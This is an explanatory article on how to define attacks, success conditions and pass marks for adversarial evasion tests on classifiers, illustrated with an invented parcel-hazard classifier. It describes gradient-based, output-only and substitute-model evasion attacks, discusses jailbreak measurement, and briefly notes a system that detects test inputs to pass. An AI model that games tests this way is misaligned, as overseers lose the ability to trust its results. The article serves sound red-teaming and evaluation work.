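# Success criteria for adversarial evasion tests on classifiers: from a suspected attack to a test case

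## Classifiers, evasion and the attacker a test assumes

An adversarial evasion test is an experiment on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. The testers deliberately alter inputs and record whether the classifier now sorts them wrongly. The test makes sense for any system that someone has a reason to cheat, such as a spam filter, a malware scanner or the face recognition that protects an account. To reach a verdict, the testers have to decide beforehand which attacker they are imitating, how far that attacker may change an input, what counts as a success, and how many successes the system's owner will tolerate.

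The parcel company in this example is invented, as are all its figures. It asks senders to upload a photo of each parcel in an app. A classifier checks the photo for hazard labels, the printed diamonds that mark flammable or corrosive contents. Researchers also call a classifier's output a label, so "hazard label" here means only the printed diamond.

For each photo, the classifier computes one score per category. Most image classifiers then apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the category with the highest number becomes the label. A box with a flammable diamond might get 0.91 for "flammable", 0.06 for "no hazard" and 0.03 for "corrosive", so it goes to the flammables cage. With only two categories, a single score is enough, and the label depends on which side of a threshold it falls. The company acts only on the label, but an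 attacker also cares about the scores, because they change gradually and are therefore much easier to push than a label that flips all at once.

### Accuracy and rare faults

Developers usually judge a classifier on a held-out test set, which contains inputs with known correct answers that come from the same source as the training data but were kept out of training. The share it classifies correctly is its accuracy, or clean accuracy when stressing that nobody has tampered with the inputs. Using this number to predict performance in real use assumes that the inputs in use resemble the test inputs, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. Honest senders' photos roughly fit that assumption, but a sender who wants petrol to travel as ordinary freight does not pick a photo at random. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made this objection in *Evasion attacks against machine learning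 at test time*, which first appeared at a conference in 2013. They were writing about spam and malware detection, where people change the inputs they write to get past the filter.

How much can random testing miss? Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a small calculation. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion, and a tester tries a million inputs at random. The chance of seeing even one failure is

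$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0009995,$$

just under 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases the tester sees a million correct answers and cannot tell this system from one that never fails. To have a 95% chance of meeting the fault once, the tester would need about three billion trials.

An attacker does not face those odds, because an attacker can search for the fault. A pure black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^236 different forms, so a fault that affects only a billionth of them still affects about 10^227. A clean record on random inputs is therefore very weak evidence that a classifier has no such fault, though the calculation doesn't show that any particular classifier has one. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a strong attacker searches hard and finds no failure, that is good evidence that chance won't produce one either.

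### Evasion and where the idea came from

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gives a wrong output. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. An input designed to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. In the cases that made the subject famous, the original and altered images look the same to a person.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US standards institute NIST publishes as AI 100-2, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early instances of adversarial examples to theoretical work from 1988 and to 2004 papers on fooling simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial examples against more complicated models. One was Biggio's group, and the other was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term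 "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

Szegedy and colleagues ran some of their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. One of their networks misread only 1.54% of the test images. They took images from the training set, which this network classified perfectly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong digit. With an average change of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the network got every image wrong. Larger random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. Each image therefore had a misclassified version close to it, but random noise rarely produced one.

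Those networks are old and tiny by present standards, but newer ones share the weakness. Vassilev and colleagues still describe protection against adversarial examples as an unsolved challenge, and theorists are still studying the problem in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### How an attacker finds the change

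Training a neural network relies on the gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise or fall if each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, increased slightly. The training program repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker with a copy of the network can instead keep the weights fixed, calculate the gradient for each pixel of the photo, and adjust each pixel slightly in the direction that *raises* the error.

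*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why tiny changes can be enough, using a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The attacker shifts each of n pixels by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then moves the score in the same direction, so the total change is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 0.01 (invented numbers), each pixel moves the score by only 0.0001, but together they move it by 1. If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each shift at random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical change is ε × m × √n, or 0.01, which is a hundredth of the effect from shifts of the same size. This is roughly why noise did so little in the digit experiment.

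Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the trick to carry over. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the measure of error. On a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The shift was 0.25 per pixel, which is quite visible, though people still read such digits without trouble. They likened classifiers of this kind to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data and a sham elsewhere. Their account of the cause has rivals (another is that networks rely on patterns people do not perceive), but the attack works whichever is right.

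Stronger attacks take many small steps. In the version that Biggio and colleagues used, the attacker moves the image a little in the most damaging direction, pulls it back to a set limit if the total change exceeds that limit, and repeats until further steps stop helping. They used this method to alter an image of a "3" until a classifier took it for a "7". Each step changed the total grey level by 10 units, with a cap of 5,000 units over 784 pixels. They continued past the first wrong answer. An input that only just crosses the threshold stops working when the owner adjusts the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker continues until the classifier is confidently wrong.

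All of this requires access to the model's internals. An attacker who sees only outputs can still estimate the gradient if the system returns scores, by repeatedly making small changes to a photo, submitting it and comparing the scores. If the system returns only the label, one method starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original photo, keeping only the steps after which the answer is still wrong.

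A third method needs little access to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to create an adversarial input, and sends that input to the real system in the hope that both make the same mistake. Szegedy and colleagues measured how often this happened among six models that classify digits. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% of the images, depending on the pair of models.

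The number of submissions an attack needs matters to a company that could cap them. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent output-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page of security guidance from a non-profit body, gives a figure of thousands for an attacker without knowledge of the model, and none on the target for an attack through a substitute model. The first two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Vassilev and colleagues describe the better recent techniques, while OWASP offers a rule of thumb for setting upload limits. By OWASP's arithmetic, an attack that needs 10,000 submissions takes about a week at one a minute. The parcel company can therefore slow some attackers down with a limit, but it would be rash to treat that as a defence against all of them.

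### The threat model

A test's threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and it determines which of these attackers the test should imitate. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because without one, the claim "this classifier is robust" is often either impossible to refute or refuted by any experiment. An attacker with no limits can refute it by replacing the photo with a different one.

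*Goal.* Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. Other attacks aim to make a system unavailable or to extract private information from it. An untargeted evasion attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted one needs a particular wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls these error-generic and error-specific evasion. Our smuggler's attack is targeted because a box of petrol has to be labelled "no hazard", and the label "corrosive" would only send it to a different cage.

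*Knowledge.* A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its design, weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and works from the system's outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the weights.

Black-box attacks are more practical, as the NIST taxonomy points out, and few parcel senders will have the company's model file. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless advise assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its defences. They borrow the rule from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep only a key secret, which they can replace if it leaks. A classifier's design is a poor secret by that standard. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained a substitute on just 100 examples and evaded their classifiers almost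 as often as an attacker with full knowledge did.

A classifier that withstands every possible white-box attacker also withstands the black-box ones, since they can do nothing that a better-informed attacker could not, but withstanding every black-box attacker doesn't guarantee that it withstands the white-box ones. A successful white-box attack also doesn't show whether a sender with only the app could have done the same. It probably makes sense for the parcel company to test white-box first, because its testers already have the model file, and to run a black-box test only if the first result is bad and someone doubts that it matters.

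An attacker's *capabilities* are what they can control or access. The NIST taxonomy lists several, including control of the training data and of the source code, but evasion needs only what it calls testing data control, the power to alter inputs at the time of use. A sender who uploads a photo has this power. If the app displays the label it assigns, the sender also has query access.

The upload makes the attack easier because the sender can edit the file and set each pixel directly. Someone who attacks a camera on a conveyor belt has to print the pattern, which may not work at the camera's angle or in its light. Researchers often assume direct control of the pixels without saying so. That assumption is correct for this app, but for many systems it overstates what the attacker can do. The last part of the capability is the limit on how much the attacker may change, known as the perturbation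 budget.

Real attackers may not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. A threat model that allows only faint changes to pixels excludes such attackers, and the company should exclude them only if it has decided to.

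### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

A red team is a group of people who test a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's consent. Definitions differ slightly. The NIST glossary describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa reserve the term for third-party evaluation and treat it as part of ordinary software testing.

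A red team can report a single example of evasion, such as a photo of a box with a diamond-shaped flammable label and an altered copy that the classifier calls "no hazard". One such pair proves that the failure exists, and the team may use any method and any photo to find it. But the pair doesn't show how common the failure is, because the team may have tried one photo or five thousand.

The team can instead measure a rate. To do this, it has to fix the inputs, the attack and the limits in advance, then count every attempt, including those that failed. Biggio and colleagues did this with 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. They let the attacker add up to 50 keywords to a malicious file but remove nothing, and set the detector's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Then they plotted the share of malicious files that the detector missed against the number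 of keywords added. The share at zero additions is the ordinary miss rate. For the simplest detectors, five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file through.

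## From a suspicion to a written test case

The parcel company's red team suspects that pixel changes can make the system classify a flammable-goods label as ordinary. That suspicion is too vague to test, because "can" could mean one photo in a million or most of them. The team has to turn it into a test case, which is a written, repeatable test of one hypothesis that specifies the inputs, attack, limits, success condition and pass mark. The pass mark is the threshold on a measured rate that decides whether the system passes. The company has set it at 5%, which is invented for this example, like all the company's figures. How to justify a pass mark is covered later.

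### Existence, rate and comparison

The suspicion might be an existence hypothesis that some small change to some photo of a flammable diamond makes the classifier answer "no hazard". One example proves it if the classifier reads the original photo correctly, the change stays within the limit, and the version in use answers "no hazard" again when someone else submits the altered file.

A search that finds nothing does not disprove the hypothesis. Even if each pixel of a 784-pixel digit image can only stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the image has 3^784 (about 10^374) possible versions, and a gradient search might check a few thousand of them. Disproving the hypothesis requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change works on any photo the hypothesis covers.

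A rate hypothesis is a claim about frequency, in this case that such changes fool the classifier on more than 5% of inputs. Even ten successful examples can't test this claim, because they could come from 40 photos (25%) or from 4,000 (0.25%). The team needs to test every photo in a sample from a stated pool and count how many fool the classifier. The measured rate can fall on either side of 5% by chance, so a result close to 5% is weak evidence unless the sample is large.

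A successful attack also supports a broader conclusion than a failed one. If the team's attack fools the classifier on 12% of a large sample, attackers can fool it on more than 5%, because at least one attack does. If the attack fools it on only 2%, the team has refuted the hypothesis only for that attack, and a better one might fool it on 30%.

Testing a comparison hypothesis, such as "version 2 is harder to fool", requires two rates that measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss this problem for jailbreaks, attacks that get a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. They begin with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those numbers describe the patients in the trial. To claim that the new treatment is better,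 the researchers must infer something about other patients. They must also defend three-year survival as the measure, since side effects and cost might matter too. If they had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, enrolling more patients would not have made the comparison valid.

The parcel company would make the same mistake if it attacked version 1 using the model file and version 2 only through the app. Version 2 would probably look more robust even if the two files were identical. A fair comparison keeps the photos, the limits, the success condition and the attacker's knowledge the same. The team may still have to retune the attack program for version 2, since an attack tuned to version 1 may fail there because of an incidental difference.

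### Four levels between a worry and a percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues also adapt a four-level framework from measurement theory in the social sciences to check what a measured rate represents. The top level is a goal that is still vague, such as finding out whether a model is safe. Testers make the goal exact (systematization), which produces a probabilistic threat model. They then turn the threat model into a protocol that somebody can carry out (operationalization). Executing the protocol produces the measured rate.

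In practice, Chouldechova and colleagues complain, many studies jump from a loose idea of safety straight to prompts and percentages, and leave the probabilistic threat model unwritten. It has three parts:

- success criteria *s*, which settle for any response whether it counts as a success;
- a distribution *D* of the requests that an attacker might make;
- conditions *C*, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

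An ordinary threat model already contains the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The main addition is the distribution, because a rate such as 5% is meaningless unless the reader knows what distribution it was measured over.

For a classifier f, let x be a photo drawn from D, and let A(x) be the altered photo that an attack obeying C produces from it. The company wants to know

$$\alpha=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,s\big(x,\;A(x),\;f(A(x))\big)=1\,\big],$$

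the probability that the attack succeeds on a photo drawn at random. Nobody can observe α directly. The team estimates it from n sample photos, with a practical rule J standing in for the ideal criteria s:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(x_i,\;A(x_i),\;f(A(x_i))\big).$$

| Level | Jailbreak test | Parcel test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn how readily the model complies with harmful requests | Learn how readily a sender can pass off flammable goods as ordinary |
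| Probabilistic threat model | What counts as a harmful response, which requests attackers make, what attackers know and can do | What counts as a false "no hazard", which photos senders upload, what senders know and can change |
| Protocol | A list of prompts, a jailbreak method, a judge that marks the responses | A sample of photos, an attack program with its settings, a script that checks labels and limits |
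| Measured rate | Share of requests on which the judge marks a success | Share of photos on which the script marks a success |

The right-hand column applies the framework to classifiers, which Chouldechova and colleagues did not try, as they wrote about language models. The step is smaller than it looks, since earlier work on the security of machine learning inspired their probabilistic threat model. But they leave out attacks that use a model's weights, which in their view need a different set-up, and the parcel company's white-box test is such an attack. The four levels still seem to apply, but C has to grant access to the gradient, and A has to compute a new alteration for each photo. Classifiers are easier in one respect, because they normally give an identical file the same label, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attacker may gain by asking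 again.

Once the team has separated the levels, it can tell a bad definition from a bad measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine testers who count any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. Anyone can apply this rule without error, but the resulting rate has nothing to do with safety. The company would make a similar mistake if it counted every photo on which the "flammable" score dropped by 0.1 as a success. Boxes go to a cage according to the label, and a drop from 0.91 to 0.81 doesn't change the label, so testing more photos would not fix the definition.

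The protocol can also fail to match a sound definition. Chouldechova and colleagues reread a published set of 160 prompts that its makers had intended as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. The benchmark can count a successful attack when a model answers the harmless two, even though the model has done nothing wrong. The company would have this problem if its sample included photos in which the diamond was out of frame, because "no hazard" might then be a fair reading of the picture. It would have a related problem if its developers had taken all the photos in a bright studio, since D consists of snapshots from senders' hallways. The rule J can err too, and whether it does depends on what exactly counts as a success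 on one photo.

### What the published procedures settle

The parcel company can use an existing order of work, though no single one is accepted. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of AI red teaming. It recommends asking the people behind a system, before anyone builds it, what they absolutely cannot allow it to do. The company would answer that petrol must not travel as ordinary freight.

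The evasion test in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* comes closest to the parcel case. Testers first write down which altered inputs count as feasible. They set a limit on the change and consider whether an attacker could produce the input, given how the system collects its data. For instance, an attacker who has to fool a low-resolution camera has little scope for small, precise changes.

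The testers then search in up to four ways:

1. with the model's parameters, if an attacker could have them;
2. with only the model's outputs;
3. with a substitute model;
4. with changes that someone who understands the task would think of, such as showing a red balloon on a pavement to a system that recognises stop signs.

One feasible input with unacceptable consequences is enough for the system to fail, so testers can skip the remaining methods once they find one. Otherwise they continue until they have spent as much effort as the attacker would be able and willing to spend.

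The OWASP procedure's worked example is a system that estimates a horse's age from a photo. The testers skip the search that uses the model's parameters, because an outsider is very unlikely to steal the model. Their search using only the model's outputs finds no input that is both feasible and harmful. But they assume the attacker is an experienced machine-learning expert with several days to spare, and a database of horse photos with ages is available, so the testers train a substitute model on it. Some inputs that fool the substitute also fool the real system, and one of them causes unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

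This tests an existence hypothesis, which makes sense where a single failure is intolerable. It produces no rate, because the testers can stop after the first evasion they find. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that some systems suffer unacceptable harm only from a series of evasions, and for those a rate would be more informative. Skipping the white-box search is debatable, because Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, though the substitute did show that an outsider could reach the weakness.

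The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers systems built on language models. Its attacks are therefore mostly prompts, but the order of work carries over:

- In step 6 the team writes risk scenarios, setting out what could go wrong, where, and with what damage. People who know the business take part.
- In step 7 the team writes attack scenarios, each with an environment to attack, a point of access and a combination of techniques.
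- In step 8 the team tries attacks on the model, adapts the ones that work into a reproducible procedure, and runs that procedure against the whole system.

One of the institute's examples is a language model whose output includes commands that another program runs. The team checks whether a malicious prompt gets past the input filters, whether the model then writes a harmful command, and whether that command gets past the output filters and runs. The parcel team could follow an altered photo the same way, through the app's resizing and compression, then the classifier, to the cage where the box ends up.

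ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, covers testing of the machine-learning component but not of its integration with the rest of the system. ETSI uses "test case" more narrowly than the parcel team does, to mean the input data given to the component. A "test oracle" is the means of judging the result. Results are harder to judge for AI than for ordinary software because testers do not know the right output for every input in advance. An evasion test avoids part of that difficulty by starting from photos with known labels.

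ETSI defines a test case as "passed" if it detected no vulnerability and "failed" if it identified one. This definition of passing is rightly modest, because a pass shows only that a search found nothing. ETSI also describes adequacy criteria, which testers can use to measure their progress and decide when to stop. The OWASP AI Exchange instead ties the stopping point to the attacker's effort. That is probably more useful for the parcel company, which can ask how many days of work a smuggler would put in.

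OWASP (2025) has also released version 1 of an *AI Testing Guide*, a set of repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data layers of an AI system. The model-layer tests include one for evasion attacks.

Neither the OWASP AI Exchange's evasion test nor steps 6 to 8 of the Japanese guide specify a percentage at which a system fails, so a team that follows either procedure and wants to test a rate has to set the pass mark itself.

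### The parcel company's test case

The red team settles on the rate hypothesis that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier can alter pixels, within a budget ε, so that the classifier labels more than 5% of photos of flammable diamonds "no hazard". The draft test case has eleven fields, and all its entries are invented.

| Field | Entry in the draft |
|---|---|
| System version | The model file in use, with its checksum, plus the app's resizing and compression steps |
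| Attacker goal | The label "no hazard" for a box with a flammable diamond |
| Access | White-box; the attacker sets the pixels of the uploaded file directly |
| Allowed change | A budget ε on the pixels; its value and the way to measure it are still open |
| Query and compute limits | No cap on queries; the same number of gradient steps for every photo |
| Input sample | Photos of flammable diamonds, drawn at random from real uploads, with hand-checked labels; the number is still open |
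| Success condition | The classifier labels the altered photo "no hazard", and the change is within the budget |
| Aggregation | One result per photo, however many steps the attack takes; the denominator is still open |
| Pass mark | The system fails if the rate is above 5% |
| Control runs | Unaltered photos, random changes of the same size, and photos of harmless parcels |
| Logging | Every photo and every attempt, including the failures |

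Each open entry needs more argument than fits in a table. For example, if a test case omits the denominator, "5%" could mean 5% of all the photos or 5% of those the model got right before the attack. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for software that tests models against attacks, calls performance on the first group "robust" and performance on the second "adversarial".

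The test case records the *system version* because an old result may not hold after the classifier is retrained. The checksum, a short code computed from the file, shows whether the tested file is the one in use. ETSI adds a precaution against a system that detects the adversarial examples in a test and behaves differently from normal so that it passes. The parcel team can guard against this by selecting its own photos and not showing them to the developers.

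The entry for *query and compute limits* would change if the company later ran a black-box test. A cap of about 10,000 queries would imitate a smuggler who uses one account to send a query every minute for a week. In the white-box test, the testers have the model file and can query it as often as they like. They still have to record the number of gradient steps, because attacks with 10 steps and 1,000 steps can succeed at very different rates on the same photos.

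The *control runs* guard against several misreadings. Unaltered photos show how often the classifier errs without an attacker. A control run can also suggest that the test inputs are flawed, as with the prompt set that Chouldechova and colleagues reread. Its makers reported that language models from 2023 complied with 31% to 52% of the supposedly harmful requests, depending on the model, without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues asked whether the models were really so unsafe or the prompts were failing to measure safety, and their reading of the prompts pointed to the second explanation.

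Testing random changes of the same size shows how much the attack's success depends on the attacker's choice of direction. If random noise fools the classifier almost as often as the attack does, the company has a problem with ordinary bad photos, which could explain the errors without a smuggler.

The test also needs photos of harmless parcels. Without them, a classifier that labelled everything "flammable" would pass with a rate of 0%, even though it would send parcels of books to the flammables cage. The OWASP AI Exchange calls such checks positive testing and recommends running them alongside the attacks, to make sure that security measures do not ruin the system's normal performance.

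For each photo, the team should log the original and altered files, the correct label, the classifier's label and scores before and after the change, the size of the change, the number of steps and the random seed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that testers often cannot correct a badly defined rate afterwards without very detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the red team's report of its results to explain why the team deemed an attack successful. It also warns that automated scans of language-model systems return many false positives, which are failed attacks that the tool counts as successful, so an expert has to check the results by hand. The parcel team can have an expert check a few dozen of its supposed successes in the same way.

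"Success" can mean that an attack worked or that the system withstood it. The OWASP AI Exchange's procedure uses both senses. Testers search for successful evasion and, after a failed test, repair the system and repeat the test "until successful". A manager who reads "success rate: 96%" in a summary could reasonably mistake one meaning for the other. The parcel company therefore uses "succeed" only for attacks and "pass" or "fail" only for the system, so a high attack success rate always means that the classifier did badly.

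### Fixing the criteria before the run

These entries are of little use if the company can revise them after seeing the result. In a hypothetical run on 100 photos of flammable diamonds, the classifier labels 96 correctly before the attack and labels the other four "corrosive". The team attacks only the 96, and the classifier then labels seven of them "no hazard" and five "corrosive".

If every wrong label counts, the rate is 16 out of 100, or 16%. If only a change from the correct label to "no hazard" counts, it is 7 out of 96, or 7.3%. Suppose the classifier gave "no hazard" a score above 0.9 on three of those seven photos, and someone proposes that only confident errors are serious. The rate then falls to 3 out of 96, or 3.1%, and the system passes.

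Each of these rules is defensible, but a manager who has seen all three results and has to launch on Monday will be tempted to choose the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same temptation from the attacker's side. Testers can raise a success rate by changing the aggregation without improving the attack, which they compare to moving the goal posts. They focus on whether two rates are comparable and do not prescribe a procedure for registering criteria in advance. Still, their point supports writing the rule down first fairly directly, since a rule chosen after the run can depend on the result it is supposed to judge.

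Repeating the run is a less obvious way to cheat, and people can do it in good faith. Suppose that the true rate is 8%, so the system ought to fail, and that the company tests 50 photos. It passes if the attack succeeds on two or fewer, which happens by luck about 23% of the time. If the company draws 50 new photos after each failure and stops as soon as it passes, then with up to three runs its chance of passing is

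$$1-(1-0.226)^3\approx 0.54.$$

A system that should fail will now pass more than half the time. The test case should therefore state how many runs the team will make, and the team should report them all. If the team repeats the test after a real repair, however, the new result belongs to a new version of the system.

The Japan AI Safety Institute advises red teams to modify their attack scenarios, or add new ones, when they discover something during the attack. This advice is right for finding failures, since a real smuggler would also change plans. A team that wants to measure how often an attack works can follow it too, provided that it explores first on a separate set of photos. The team then settles the attack and the rules before opening the sample it will use to calculate the rate. If someone finds a much better attack halfway through testing that sample, the team finishes the test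 as planned, reports the new attack as proof that the failure exists, and writes another test case to measure how often the new attack works.

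## What counts as a success on one input

The draft test case records a success when the classifier labels the altered photo "no hazard" and the change is within the budget. A script can apply this rule to most photos without trouble, but on a few it will return a verdict that nobody on the team would defend. The team can find those cases early by writing the rule as a function and trying awkward photos on it. The function takes the original photo x, the altered photo x′, the true label y and the system's output o, and returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise:

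$$s(x,x',y,o)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=\text{flammable},\; o=\text{no hazard},\; d(x,x')\le\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here d is the distance that measures the change, and ε is the budget, whose size is a separate decision.

### Four conditions on one photo

Other tests put a different requirement on o. An untargeted attack succeeds if o ≠ y, and a targeted one succeeds if o is the label the attacker chose. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, defines the two in much the same way. A company may instead care about one harmful confusion, whatever the attacker was aiming at. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where defenders may only mind if a malicious program passes as harmless. Some researchers count any change of prediction, so they compare o with the label the classifier gave the original photo and don't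 need the true label.

The table shows all four conditions applied to one photo of a diamond-shaped "flammable" hazard sign. The attack's target label is "corrosive", perhaps because the testers' software picks target labels at random.

| Label before | Label after | Any wrong label | Chosen label ("corrosive") | Hazard read as "no hazard" | Changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flammable | corrosive | success | success | – | success |
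| flammable | no hazard | success | – | success | success |
| corrosive | flammable | – | – | – | success |
| no hazard | no hazard | success | – | success | – |

Suppose a parcel company's classifier labels parcels by hazard, and the correct label for a parcel of petrol is "flammable". A tester who counts only the attacker's chosen label records a failure when an attack aimed at "corrosive" produces "no hazard", even though the petrol then travels as ordinary freight. Counting every changed prediction would include that case, but it would also record a success when an attack changes a mistaken "corrosive" to "flammable", which corrects the classifier. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) points out that a system's designer doesn't know which label an attacker wanted, so the designer may count any attack that affects the prediction. The parcel company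 can use a narrower criterion because it knows which mistake would hurt it.

The success rate can depend heavily on whether a test counts targeted or untargeted successes. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel in small photos from a noisy version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. They attacked three networks with 500 photos each, running nine targeted attacks per photo, one for each wrong class. They counted an untargeted success if at least one of the nine worked, and by that count they fooled the networks on 69%, 73% and 64% of the photos. But on average they could push a photo into only about two of the nine wrong classes, so roughly one targeted attack in five worked. Those networks are long out of date, but anyone who reads "70%" or "20%" in a summary still needs to know which condition produced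 it.

The condition also affects how the team should attack. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct label, while targeted attacks raise the score of another, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying both. An attack that only lowers the score of "flammable" might keep producing "corrosive" and never "no hazard", so the parcel team should include attacks that raise the score of "no hazard".

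### Awkward cases

Suppose the classifier calls an unaltered photo of a flammable diamond "no hazard". The function returns 1 without any attack, since a change of zero is within every budget. This is a failure, but it isn't evidence of what an attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often, but not always, require the original to be classified correctly. Under that stricter rule, if the classifier reads the original as "corrosive" and the altered copy as "no hazard", the tester has to discard the photo, even though the attack has moved petrol out of a cage and into ordinary freight. Because the team logs both labels for every photo, it can still separate failures that existed before the attack from those the attack caused. Deciding which photos belong in the denominator is part of defining the rate.

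The stored label can also be wrong. Suppose two photos in a sample of 100 are labelled "flammable" but show plain boxes. The classifier correctly answers "no hazard" to both, and the script records two successes. This adds two percentage points towards a pass mark of 5%, even though the attack achieved nothing. Counting changed predictions would avoid this error but would count corrected mistakes as successes. The hand check in the draft test case is a better remedy, and the team should check most carefully the photos where the classifier's prediction differed from the stored label before the attack.

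Another false success can come from the way computers store pictures. An ordinary 8-bit photo file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attack programs usually work with fractions between 0 and 1, so they can produce values that the file can't store. For the earlier weighted-sum classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, a shift of 0.001 per pixel moves the score by 0.1 in the program's memory. But that shift is only about a quarter of a grey level (0.001 × 255 = 0.255), so every pixel rounds back to its old value when the program saves the photo, which undoes the attack. Rounding can also make a change exceed the attack's budget. If the limit is 2.6 grey levels, a shift of 2.6 is allowed but rounds to 3.

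The team should therefore round the pixel values, limit them to the range 0 to 255, save the file and load it again. It should then measure the change in the reloaded photo and run that photo through the app's processing and the classifier. If the attack no longer works, the team has learned little about the classifier's safety, because a program that searches only whole numbers from the start might still succeed on the same photo.

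#### When a detector can reject the photo

Some systems include a detector, which rejects inputs that look manipulated. Malinin and Gales argue that an attack on such a system succeeds only if it both changes the prediction and evades detection. They call the share of inputs on which an attack does both the joint success rate. The detectors they study reject an input when the model is too uncertain about it. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the labels. In the parcel version, the function would also check that the detector accepts x′.

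Earlier work has been criticized for measuring the attack and the detector separately. Suppose the classifier labels 12 of 100 altered photos "no hazard" and the detector rejects 60 of the 100. These two rates don't determine the joint success rate, which is how often an altered photo both fools the classifier and gets past the detector. Multiplying 12% by the 40% that get past the detector gives 4.8%, a pass, but this assumes that the detector rejects successful and unsuccessful alterations equally often. If all 60 rejected photos come from the 88 on which the attack failed, the joint success rate is 12%.

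The result also depends on how readily the detector rejects inputs. Malinin and Gales report the joint success rate at the threshold where it equals the share of natural inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. This makes detectors comparable, but a company might choose a different threshold, since at a joint success rate of 10% it would also reject one in ten natural photos. The company must also decide what happens after a photo is rejected. The attack fails if a clerk inspects the parcel, but succeeds if the app lets the parcel through without a label.

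#### When the classifier is random

A classifier can give the same file different labels, for instance because a defence crops each photo at random before classifying it. Suppose an altered photo comes back as "no hazard" on 30% of submissions. A sender with one try succeeds three times in ten. A sender who can submit the photo five times and keep the best answer succeeds with probability

$$1-0.7^5\approx 0.83.$$

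The success condition therefore has to state how many submissions the sender gets, and this should follow the app's real rules.

An attack program that tries hundreds of versions of a file and stops at the first "no hazard" answer may have succeeded by chance. The team should submit the chosen file again, with fresh randomness, and count only the new answers. Carlini and colleagues also advise running the attack with the randomness fixed at one value. If the attack fails even then, it is probably not working correctly.

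### Whether the true label survives

So far the tester has taken the true label of the original photo and assumed that it also holds for the altered copy. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature, which differ in what they compare the new output with:

- the classifier's prediction for the original input;
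- the true label of the original input;
- the true label of the altered input.

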